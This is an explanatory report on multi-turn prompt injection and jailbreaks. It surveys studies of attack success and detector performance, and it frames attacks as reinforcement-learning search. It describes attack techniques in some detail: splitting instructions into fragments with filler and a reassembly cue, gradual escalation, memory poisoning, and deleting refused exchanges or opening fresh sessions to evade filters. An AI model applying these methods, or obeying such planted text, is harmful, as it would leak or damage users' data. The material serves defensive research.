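# Multi-turn prompt injection as a search problem: training attackers and detectors on simulated conversations

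## What is multi-turn prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The attacker gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Companies use these models in chatbots and in agents, which can also take actions such as opening web pages or sending email. In a multi-turn prompt injection, the attacker spreads the attempt over several messages, or over several documents and tool results that an agent reads during a task, so no single one has to look hostile.

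A turn is one message and the reply to it. For an agent, a turn is one action and the result the agent reads.

### Why injection is possible

The weakness starts with how developers build these applications. A translation service can work by adding the customer's text to a fixed instruction to translate and sending both to the model. In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which text submitted for translation made OpenAI's GPT-3 print a sentence of the submitter's choosing instead of translating. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection".

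Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. If a website inserts the name a visitor types directly into a query, the database will run any SQL commands the visitor typed as part of that name. Sending the query and the data separately prevents this. Willison hoped that model providers would offer the same separation, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

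A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database executes instructions and stores data as separate operations, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. The post warns that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and advises designers to limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

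Developers try to draw a boundary with role tags, which mark whether a passage comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. The developer's text is meant to outrank the user's, and the model should treat a tool's output as information, not as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags separate the roles inside the model. They trained probes (small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input) on identical passages of web text wrapped in different tags, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they ran the probes over a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. The wording of a passage affected the results far more than its tag did. For passages of the model's own reasoning, the probes assigned an 85% probability of being reasoning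 under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the experimenters relabelled the entire conversation as user text.

One chat about gardening is a small case study, though the researchers report the same pattern in other models. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data through injected tool output. The success rate rose from 2% in the attempts where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% in those where they measured the most.

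The flaw remains unfixed, and agents have made it more dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports a 2026 conference talk in which Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, said that no mechanism reliably separates the developer's text, the user's text and retrieved content. Fogel added that a successful injection, which once produced a bad answer, can now set off a chain of real actions.

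### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application, as in Goodside's translation examples, where the only damage was that the application returned a silly sentence instead of a French translation.

Indirect prompt injection comes through content that the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and their own test applications. Until then, they wrote, everyone had assumed that the attacker was the user. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate with no access to the recruiter's system has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. Greshake and colleagues also described attacks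 in stages, where a small planted instruction tells the model to fetch a larger one from elsewhere, so the injection already takes more than one turn.

A jailbreak instead aims to get a model to produce content that it learned to refuse in safety training. Suppose a company has trained its chatbot never to write crude insults, and a user gets one by asking for it as a line for a character in a play. The user has overcome the chatbot's training. No third party is involved, and there need not be any developer's instruction for the user to override.

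Writers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, instead classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, has an entry called *LLM Jailbreak*. It includes getting the model to invoke tools among the attacker's purposes, which many people would class as injection, and it also counts tampering with a model's weights as jailbreaking.

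The confusion between prompt injection and jailbreaking is worse for multi-turn attacks, because so much of the research is on jailbreaks. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, claims to measure "multi-turn prompt injection and jailbreak attacks" and reports a single success rate for both, although its summary makes clear that it concentrated on jailbreaks. Computer Weekly's article on the study, *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, also refers to multi-turn "prompt injection or jailbreaking". *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) does the reverse, listing indirect prompt injection in its survey of multi-turn jailbreaks.

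The terminology matters because a detector that "detects multi-turn attacks" can catch most attacks of one kind and none of another. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) presents a detector that searches each message for suspicious phrases and adds up the evidence over the conversation. The paper calls the problem multi-turn prompt injection, but Corll built nearly all of the test attacks from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, because no public dataset of multi-turn injections existed. The detector caught 90.8% of the attacks in those conversations, but none in SafeMTData, a set of jailbreaks that approach a forbidden subject through gradual, innocent-looking steps.

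This report uses "prompt injection" in the narrow sense given at the start, and treats a study that measures whether a model produced forbidden content as a study of jailbreaks, whatever term appears in its title. Jailbreak results may well carry over to injection, but they call for caution because an injection attacker often gets less feedback. A jailbreaker sees each reply and can adapt the next message to it. *Transient Turn Injection* (2026) describes an attacker who does this, opening with something benign or ambiguous and basing each new message on the model's previous answers. Someone who plants a web page for an agent to find often sees no replies.

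An agent's conversation can include tool outputs, retrieved passages and intermediate reasoning as well as chat messages, as *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes. Any of these may carry part of the attack.

### A toy case: the code word

For example, an assistant might run in a sandbox, a closed test environment with no real users or data. The developer's instructions contain a code word, say "heron", and a rule that the assistant must not reveal it but should otherwise help with anything. Revealing the word does no harm, so this kind of case is convenient for experiments. It also has a real precedent, since Willison showed in 2022 that an injection could make a translation service print the developer's private instructions.

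The assistant is the target, the model or agent under attack. The attacker model is a language model prompted or trained to produce attacks for testing. It is told that there is a code word but not what the word is. It might ask for the word outright and be refused, or it might spend several turns collecting small facts about the word, each too minor for the assistant to withhold, until only one word fits. This is direct injection, since the attacker's requests override the developer's rule. The injection would be indirect if the assistant had a tool for opening files and the attacker's instructions were planted in one of them. Neither version is a jailbreak, because models aren't safety-trained to avoid talking about herons.

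When the conversation ends, a judge decides whether the attack worked. The judge may be a simple rule or another language model. The obvious rule is to search the assistant's replies for "heron". But if the attacker guesses the word by luck and the assistant answers that it cannot say whether the word is "heron", this rule counts a success even though the assistant has confirmed nothing. If the assistant gives the word away one letter per reply, the rule counts a failure. A language model can handle such cases better but makes its own errors. Chang and colleagues, who used one, warn that their results may include false positives and false negatives.

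A detector is a model or rule, separate from the target it protects, that flags attacks. It is easily confused with the judge because both read the conversation and return a verdict. The judge is given the secret and checks whether the target revealed it. The detector, in use, has to recognise an attempt, preferably before the target reveals the secret. If the attacker model probes for ten turns and gets nothing, the judge should record a failure, but the detector should still flag the attack. A detector also leaves the target unchanged. Training the target to keep the secret better is a different defence, so evidence that one works does not show that the other does.

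### Reinforcement learning in plain words

A developer can train the attacker model on transcripts of good attacks, if any exist. Reinforcement learning works without transcripts. It uses a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action, and a reward, which is a number for how well things went. After the policy acts, a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

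In the toy case, the policy is the attacker model, and its action is the next message, chosen based on the conversation so far. The record of one conversation is a trajectory. Suppose the attacker has eight conversations with the assistant, and the judge gives a reward of 1 if the assistant reveals the word and 0 otherwise. Two of the eight succeed, so the average reward is 0.25. A common method compares each trajectory's reward with that average. It makes the attacker's messages in the two successful conversations somewhat more probable and those in the six failures somewhat less probable, then runs the adjusted model through more conversations. After many rounds, the attacker may find approaches that nobody showed it.

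Training has two difficulties even in an example this small. First, the only reward comes at the end of the conversation and doesn't identify which of ten messages made the difference, so a pointless remark in a winning conversation is reinforced as much as the decisive question. Second, the algorithm reinforces whatever the judge rewards. If the judge counts every appearance of "heron" in a reply as a success, training can produce an attacker that lists bird names until the assistant repeats one of them.

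Long tasks make the late reward a bigger problem, but they are also where reinforcement learning has the most to offer. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that the company trained with reinforcement learning against its own browser agent, partly because the agent may need many steps before anyone can tell whether an attack has worked. The same conversations can train the target to resist if the reward is reversed, or train a detector if the reward is for correct alarms. For the attacker, the whole process is a search through possible conversations.

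### How to count successes and alarms

Attack success rate is the share of attack goals achieved under a stated budget and judge. The budget is the number of turns, retries, restarts and queries the attacker may use, and a rate means little without it. If each attempt at the code word independently works 10% of the time, an attacker with ten attempts against the same assistant gets the word about 65% of the time. Chang and colleagues note that repeating a prompt against their models could also raise the success rate. Success rates also depend on whether the attacker gets one turn or many. In Cisco's later tests of 15 proprietary models, they ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single-turn attacks and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn ones (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

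Detectors need other measures, because they can fail by missing attacks or by flagging harmless conversations. Corll's test contained 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones, most of the latter real chats between people and ChatGPT. The outcomes were these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack conversations | 534 | 54 | 588 |
| Harmless conversations | 121 | 9,945 | 10,066 |

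Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 534 of 588, or 90.8%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 121 of 10,066, or 1.20%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 534 of 655, or 81.5%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Corll's detector had an F1 of 85.9%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. The detector's accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, was 98.4%, but accuracy is not very informative when attacks are rare, because a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 94.5% on the same conversations.

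Precision also falls as attacks become rarer. Attacks made up 5.5% of Corll's test. If they were one conversation in a thousand, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, 100,000 conversations would produce about 91 correct alarms and 1,200 false ones, a precision of roughly 7%. The false-positive rate depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will flag 18% of harmless twenty-message conversations if its errors are independent.

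All of these figures depend on a threshold. Most detectors give each conversation a score, and someone has to choose the score above which an alarm goes off. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless conversations. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, with ties counted as half. For example, if three attempts on the code word score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless conversations score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a detector that scores every attack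 above every harmless conversation has an AUROC of 1.

An AUROC computed from few conversations can depend heavily on a single one. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on detecting harmful agent runs, reports AUROC on several injection benchmarks with ten harmful and ten harmless runs for each. AUROC compares every harmful run with every harmless one, which gives 100 pairs per benchmark, so one run at the wrong end of the ranking can change the result by 0.1. A high AUROC also doesn't show how well the detector works at a particular threshold. Someone who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless conversations needs to know the recall at that false alarm rate.

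## How does an attack over many turns differ from one in a single message?

A simple defence is a filter that reads each message by itself and blocks any that looks hostile. It works best when the attacker puts the whole request into one message. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn jailbreaks, likewise states that many safety mechanisms are most reliable when the harmful intent is explicit and confined to one turn.

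Over many turns, an attacker can build up context gradually, divide the goal into parts that look harmless, adjust after each reply, or store something that takes effect later. Many attacks combine these methods. In every case, some of the evidence the filter needs is outside the message it is reading.

### Context that builds up gradually

The meaning of a message depends on what came before it. In the code-word example, "Does it live near water?" is innocent on its own, but after six questions about the size, colour and diet of the thing the secret word names, it is an attempt to get the word "heron". A filter that reads only the latest message cannot distinguish the two cases.

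*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes Crescendo, a jailbreak method from Microsoft researchers that opens with a benign prompt and moves step by step towards a forbidden subject. No single message has to contain hostile wording, so a filter that looks for such wording can miss the attack.

*MultiBreak* (2026), another jailbreak benchmark, found that six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8% in the five categories of harmful request where single-turn attacks did worst. This probably overstates the effect of the extra turns. A separate attack program wrote the single-turn prompts, so the comparison is partly between two attack methods, and choosing the categories where single-turn attacks did worst makes a large gain more likely.

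### A goal divided into harmless-looking parts

An attacker can also split a request across several messages and rely on the target to combine them. The messages don't have to escalate gradually. A filter that checks each message separately may miss the request because no single message contains all of it.

The obvious remedy is to give the filter the whole conversation, but this did not help when Gibbs and colleagues tried it. They disguised harmful requests with a simple word code and cut each prompt into several messages. Then they tested two filters, an existing toolkit called NeMo Guardrails and one of their own, each running on either GPT-3.5 or the more capable GPT-4. These are results for detectors, on jailbreaks:

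| Multi-turn attacks that got past the filter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| NeMo Guardrails, one message at a time | 45.5% | 0% |
| NeMo Guardrails, whole conversation | 62.2% | 0% |
| Researchers' filter, one message at a time | 5.2% | 0% |
| Researchers' filter, whole conversation | 17.5% | 0% |

Both GPT-3.5 filters did worse when given the whole conversation, and the GPT-4 filters had no room to improve. NeMo Guardrails on GPT-4 got its perfect score by flagging almost everything, including 96.1% of entirely harmless requests written in the same code. The researchers' own filter on GPT-4 flagged only 2.1% of those requests, but it flagged 35.7% of harmless requests that contained an alarming word, for example in a question about preventing domestic abuse.

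Splitting the attack across several messages didn't help the attacker against GPT-4 either. When Gibbs and colleagues sent the same kind of attack as one message, 51.8% got past NeMo Guardrails and 14.1% got past their own filter. One likely reason is that they counted an attack as blocked if the filter flagged any of its messages, so splitting an attack gave the filter more chances to catch it. A later section covers conversation-level detectors, which have to do better than just reading more text.

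Agents are more exposed to divided attacks because much of their work involves combining information from several places. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this with indirect prompt injection in *Divide and Inject*. Their attacker controlled some of the emails, code-repository content or Slack messages that an agent would read, but could not change the user's task or the developer's instructions. The attacker tried to make the agent leak data, delete data or damage someone's reputation.

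In a method called AdaLCPI, researchers split each malicious instruction into two incomplete fragments, buried these in long stretches of filler text, and added a cue to combine them. They rejected any version in which a fragment or the cue contained the whole instruction. A search program then revised the wording over at most 129 trial runs of the agent. The researchers compared AdaLCPI with an attack that went through the same search but kept its instruction in one piece, without filler.

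Across seven models, with 81 combinations of task and attack goal for each, the fragments succeeded 61.4% of the time on average and the complete instruction 32.8%. To find out what made the difference, Lee and colleagues took the four models with the largest gains and varied the fragments and the filler separately:

| Average success on four models | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---:|---:|
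| Complete instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Fragments and cue | 0% | 75.3% |

So neither division nor filler helped by itself. The cue also had no effect without the fragments. When the researchers removed one fragment from attacks that had worked, between 0% and 29.3% still succeeded, depending on the model and the application. Some fragments evidently revealed most of the goal, which might help a filter.

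The version that would be hardest for a filter that checks one tool result at a time put the two fragments in separate tool outputs. It succeeded 40.7% of the time on average, or 47.6% with more filler. Lee and colleagues had to change other parts of the attack to make this work, including repeating each fragment, so the drop from 61.4% can't be attributed to separation alone. These figures measure how often the attack worked on the agents, not how often a detector would miss it. A filter might well notice the cue, since an instruction to reassemble scattered text is unusual in an email.

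Success rates differed widely between models. The fragments succeeded 91.4% of the time against Gemma-4-31B and 8.6% against GPT-5.6-Luna, where every attempt with separate tool outputs failed. Against Ministral-3-14B, fragments placed together in the same retrieved content succeeded at most 63.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for TAP, an older search method that kept the instruction in one piece. When the fragments were in separate tool outputs, they succeeded 85.2% of the time, or 96.3% with more filler.

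### Adjustment after each reply

An attacker who sends a single message has to guess what will work, while one who has several turns can use each refusal to help decide what to change. A run of refused requests for much the same thing is suspicious in itself, but a filter that checks each message separately can't detect it.

*AutoAdv* (2025), a study of automated jailbreaks, reports that an attacker model that revised its approach after each reply succeeded 86% of the time over five turns, compared with 35% in a single turn. The paper attributes the improvement to adaptation, but the attacker also had more tries. Five independent attempts that each worked 35% of the time would succeed at least once in 88% of cases. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder than others, so adaptation may still have helped. The two percentages alone don't show how much of the improvement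 came from adaptation and how much from the extra tries.

An indirect injection attacker who sees no replies may still be able to test an attack beforehand, as Lee and colleagues assume. Their search program ran the target agent repeatedly, read its tool calls, and used a judge's comments on each failure to revise the fragments. Only the finished version would go into a real email or repository. An earlier fragment attack without this testing had an average success rate of 5.1% on the same models, though that comparison, too, gives the adaptive attacker far more attempts. Because all the failed attempts happen outside the defender's system, even a filter that looks for repeated failures would find none.

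### Persistence through stored state

An attack can outlast a conversation if the agent saves information for later. Suppose the sandboxed assistant keeps a file of notes. On Monday it copies one line from a planted document into the file. On Thursday, in a new conversation, it reads that line and acts on it. A filter that checks Thursday's messages will find only an ordinary request from the user, and the harmful line now looks like the assistant's own work. Lee and colleagues cite Trojan Hippo, a 2026 attack on agent memory systems, as an example of attacker-controlled text that affects an agent long after entering the system.

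In some attacks, it is also possible that only the attacker keeps the history. In *Transient Turn Injection*, the attacker model sends every message in a new session, so the target receives each one with no history, but the attacker can still adapt to the target's answers. If a filter ends one session, the attacker opens another. Reading the whole conversation would not help a defender, because each conversation is only one message long. The defender would have to link the sessions, for instance through the account that opened them, and the paper recommends risk scores and rate limits at that level.

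Despite its name, the paper measures jailbreaks. An automated classifier judged 50 responses from each of 13 models and marked between 2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 40% (Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) as unsafe. These numbers are weak evidence because the models are old and the 50 responses could come from only five starting questions with ten turns each. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the attacker model uses the full history or only the last reply. Its comparison with PAIR, a method that refines prompts using the full history, gives counts in unclear units, so it doesn't establish that separate sessions made the attack more effective. Still, a filter without memory cannot connect sessions, regardless of how often the attacks succeed.

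### When the agent reaches the planted text

Even when an injection comes in one piece, its success can depend on the number of turns, because it has no effect until the agent reads it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measures how success changes with the position of the planted text. ReAct agents alternate between written reasoning and tool calls. Rashidi set up 20 office tasks, such as looking up meetings or summarizing a file, and put a malicious instruction in the output of one of the first five tools. Rashidi counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's chosen address, file or other target appeared in a tool call.

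Against GPT-4o-mini, success fell steeply with depth:

| Position of the injection | Success in 20 runs | Runs that reached it | Runs that followed it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First tool | 60% | 18 | 12 |
| Second tool | 20% | 7 | 4 |
| Third tool | 10% | 7 | 2 |
| Fourth tool | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth tool | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Most of the later injections failed because the agent finished its task before reading them, so their failure doesn't show that later injections are safer. Every task called for only three tools, so an agent reached the fourth or fifth position only if it made unnecessary calls. Among the runs that reached the injection, the agent followed it in 12 of 18 at the first position and 4 of 7 at the second. Agents may resist better at later positions, but there were too few runs to tell. An agent on a long task would read many more tool outputs and might reach injections planted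 in much later ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the injection at any position, partly because it used fewer tools. With the injection in the first tool's output, the model called no tools in 9 of 20 runs. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not follow the injection.

Rashidi points out that cleaning only the first tool output would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks, but this figure applies to these 20 short tasks, with injection positions fixed in advance. An attacker who knew the filter checked only the first output would plant the injection somewhere else.

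### Are models weaker over many turns?

Early results suggested that models were much more vulnerable to attacks over many turns. In 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* reported that people succeeded more than 70% of the time over several turns against defences with single-digit failure rates on automated single-turn attacks. Because the multi-turn attackers were human and the single-turn attacks were automated, the number of turns may not explain the whole gap. *M2S* (2025) suggests that it doesn't, since multi-turn human jailbreaks kept much of their effectiveness when its methods condensed them into one message.

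Gibbs and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the format. They sent nearly identical jailbreak prompts to eight models, once as a single message and once in pieces over several turns, and labelled the responses by hand. The single-turn version succeeded 21.0% of the time and the multi-turn version 24.1%, but the two formats often succeeded with different prompts. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single message. With GPT-3.5, no attack worked only over several turns, and 33.3% worked only in a single message.

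GPT-3.5 may have been protected by its failure to understand most of the multi-turn prompts. It understood 16.7% of them, compared with 87.1% for Claude 3 Opus. When the researchers counted only prompts that the models understood, average attack success rose to 28.7% for one turn and 36.1% for several. The samples were small, with 382 labelled cases across all eight models. The attack success rates for Claude 3 Opus would fit five successes out of twelve in one format and one out of twelve in the other. The researchers also ran each prompt just once, so some of the difference between formats may be chance.

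Cisco ran much larger tests on 15 newer proprietary models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports on 2,006 single-turn prompts for each model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Cisco tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would add. Most of the attacks were meant to elicit typical jailbreak content, such as hate speech, but some were direct prompt injections or attempts to extract a hidden prompt. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection.

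The results for nine of the models, which include the highest and lowest rates of each kind, show how little one rate reveals about the other:

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
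| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single-turn prompts but was more than twice as vulnerable over several turns. All three Amazon models were more vulnerable to single-turn attacks than to multi-turn ones, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models. Cisco's earlier study of open-weight models had suggested a simpler pattern, with multi-turn attacks succeeding two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, according to Computer Weekly.

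The two Grok rows show the same model with reasoning off and on. When reasoning is on, the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. With this setting on, the success rate fell by 44.83 points for multi-turn attacks and by only about 10 points for single-turn attacks. Users of a finished product may not know the setting exists. The result comes from one model, so it doesn't show that reasoning would protect others.

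Attack success depended more on the model than on the multi-turn strategy. Average success rates for the five main strategies ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play, but within each strategy, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

The differences between the columns may partly come from what the attacker asked for, because Conley and Chang do not say whether the single-turn and multi-turn tests pursued the same goals. They also deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed, so the rates are not suitable estimates of how often attacks work in ordinary use.

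The multi-turn rate is also a share of attacks, not conversations, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. An attacker may need only one success per conversation. If the attacks were divided evenly among the models, Nova Lite faced about 466 in 97 conversations, and about 134 succeeded, more than one per conversation on average. The share of Nova Lite conversations with at least one success could be above or below its single-turn rate of 63.61%, depending on how the successes were distributed. So although the Amazon models resisted a larger share of multi-turn attacks than of single-turn ones, they were not necessarily more resistant per conversation.

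Single-turn and multi-turn tests find different failures, and neither is harder for every model. For example, some jailbreaks worked on GPT-3.5 only when sent as a single message. A developer who runs only one kind of test can therefore miss serious weaknesses, even if the model does well on it.

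## How can an attack be treated as a search problem?

The attacker who wants the code word can choose among a huge number of possible conversations, and in some of them the assistant reveals "heron". Finding one of these conversations is a search problem, so researchers can use methods from planning and reinforcement learning. This framing also raises the question of how much an attack's success depends on well-chosen messages and how much on the number of tries.

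### The decision process

Researchers usually model the search as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices whose results are partly random. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, set one out for multi-turn jailbreaks. It has four main parts:

- The state is the attacker's goal plus the conversation so far.
- The action is the attacker's next message.
- The transition is the target's reply. The message and the reply extend the conversation, which gives the next state.
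- The reward is the judge's verdict.

If g is the goal, m a message and y a reply, the state before turn t is sₜ = (g, m₁, y₁, …, mₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁), and the policy chooses mₜ from sₜ. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. For a conversation of n turns, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

where r is the reward on each turn. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the attacker gets a reward of 1 for the code word and γ is 0.9. A success on the second turn then has a return of 0.9, and one on the fifth turn has a return of about 0.66. Park and colleagues set γ to 1, so an early success is worth no more than a late one.

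"Markov" means the state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next, so the state includes the whole conversation and not just the last reply.

The choice of reward affects what the search finds. In Park and colleagues' model, the judge scores every reply for harmfulness, and the return is the sum of the scores. Five replies scoring 0.5 each give a return of 2.5, while four replies scoring 0 followed by a complete success scoring 1 give only 1. A policy could therefore do well by collecting partial successes. In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) instead give a whole conversation a reward of 1 if any reply passes a harmfulness threshold and 0 otherwise. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of multi-turn jailbreaks, defines success similarly, as reaching a threshold score within the turn budget.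 A threshold reward is closer to what the attacker wants, but it gives no credit for progress.

### What the attacker cannot see

The target's reply also depends on things outside the visible conversation. *MT-JailBench* assumes the attacker sees only the target's text and has no access to its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), its internal calculations or any safety classifiers around it. The attacker may not know whether a detector is running or how close the conversation is to triggering it.

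These hidden parts make the problem partially observable. At best, the attacker can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state, and update it after every reply. Suppose the assistant's instructions either forbid only stating the code word or also forbid describing it, and the attacker considers the two equally likely. The assistant refuses a question about the bird's habitat 20% of the time under the narrow rule and 80% of the time under the broad rule. If it refuses, the probability of the broad rule rises from 50% to 80%. The attacker hasn't learned a fact about the bird, but now has a reason to try something other than more questions about birds. The attacker can't learn every hidden state this way. For example, a detector that silently alerts a human moderator doesn't change the replies, so the attacker can't infer from them that it exists.

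Most attack programs don't calculate beliefs. R³, the jailbreak program in *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a language model to write a short summary of what the attacker has tried and how the target responded. The attacker model then chooses its next message from the summary, as if this were the full state. The researchers acknowledge that the full state would include the target's hidden disposition to refuse, so the Markov assumption is an approximation.

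A summary can also include failed attempts that are no longer in the conversation. When a message doesn't raise the judge's score, R³ usually deletes the message and the reply from the conversation and tries again. The target then has no record of the exchange, but R³ keeps the failure in its summary as evidence about the target. R³ can delete exchanges because many programming interfaces let the customer send the whole conversation with each request, so the customer can leave parts out. Novikova and colleagues suggest that providers keep their own records of refused exchanges.

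Each side has information that the other lacks, although Guo and colleagues describe only the target as having incomplete information, because it cannot see the attacker's goal or private reasoning. Researchers can still treat the target as part of the attacker's environment if the target stays the same throughout the search. If the defender changes the detector in response to the attack, the transitions change too, and the problem becomes a two-player game.

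### Fixed plans and plans that react

An attacker can write all five messages of a conversation before sending the first, or write each one after reading the previous reply. *MT-JailBench* calls these offline and online generation.

Reactive plans far outnumber fixed ones. With four candidate messages on each of five turns, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 fixed plans. A reactive plan needs a message for every possible series of replies. Even if the target could only answer or refuse, that would mean 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices and 4³¹ possible plans, or about 4.6 billion billion, which is too many for any program to go through. A language model avoids this problem by writing a message only for the situation that arises.

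An attacker that reacts to the target's replies also has to decide when to stop. In *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a study of interactive jailbreaks, the attacker model chooses on every turn whether to continue or end the conversation. Before training, it sometimes gave up after a refusal and sometimes continued when the target had already complied but added a disclaimer.

An indirect injection attacker who sees no replies must choose a plan in advance, but can find that plan through a reactive search, as Lee and colleagues did.

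### The size of the tree

The possible conversations form a tree. The goal is at the root, each candidate message starts a branch, and each complete conversation is a path from the root to a tip. Guo and colleagues explore such a tree when they train their attacker model, with four candidate messages per turn, up to five turns, and a limit on how many branches continue from each turn. The table shows how many times the attacker has to call the target if no branch ends early, with no limit and with a limit of eight:

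| Turn | Calls with every branch kept | Calls with at most 8 branches kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 | 256 | 32 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 |
| Total | 1,364 | 116 |

The full tree contains 1,024 complete conversations. The limit has no effect on the first turn, which produces only four branches. After the second turn, the program keeps eight of the 16 branches, and each of these produces four more on the next turn. Even the full tree includes only four of the messages the attacker could have sent at each point and only one of the target's possible replies to each.

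Cutting branches reduces the number of calls, but it helps the attacker only if the program keeps the right branches. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 conversations succeeds. If the program picks the eight survivors at random, the branch leading to that conversation has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving the second turn and a 1 in 4 chance of surviving each of the third and fourth, or 1 in 32 overall. Running 32 different complete conversations picked at random would give the same chance but take 160 calls instead of 116. If a judge could always identify the right branch, the program could keep just that one each turn and would need only 20 calls.

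Real judges seem to be much closer to the random case. Novikova and colleagues tested whether scores from R³'s judge, which rated each reply from 0 to 100, predicted success later in the conversation. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the scores had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.70. On a smaller set of tasks it was about 0.5, no better than guessing. On HarmBench, later success was two to five times as likely once the score rose above 20, but further increases added little. The score indicated that the target had begun to engage with the request, but not how close it was to complying.

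Very high scores were a disadvantage in R³ because the program normally kept a turn only if its score beat the best so far. Once a conversation had scored above 80 without succeeding, almost no turn could beat that score, so the program used up its retries. Such conversations later succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those whose best score was between 40 and 60.

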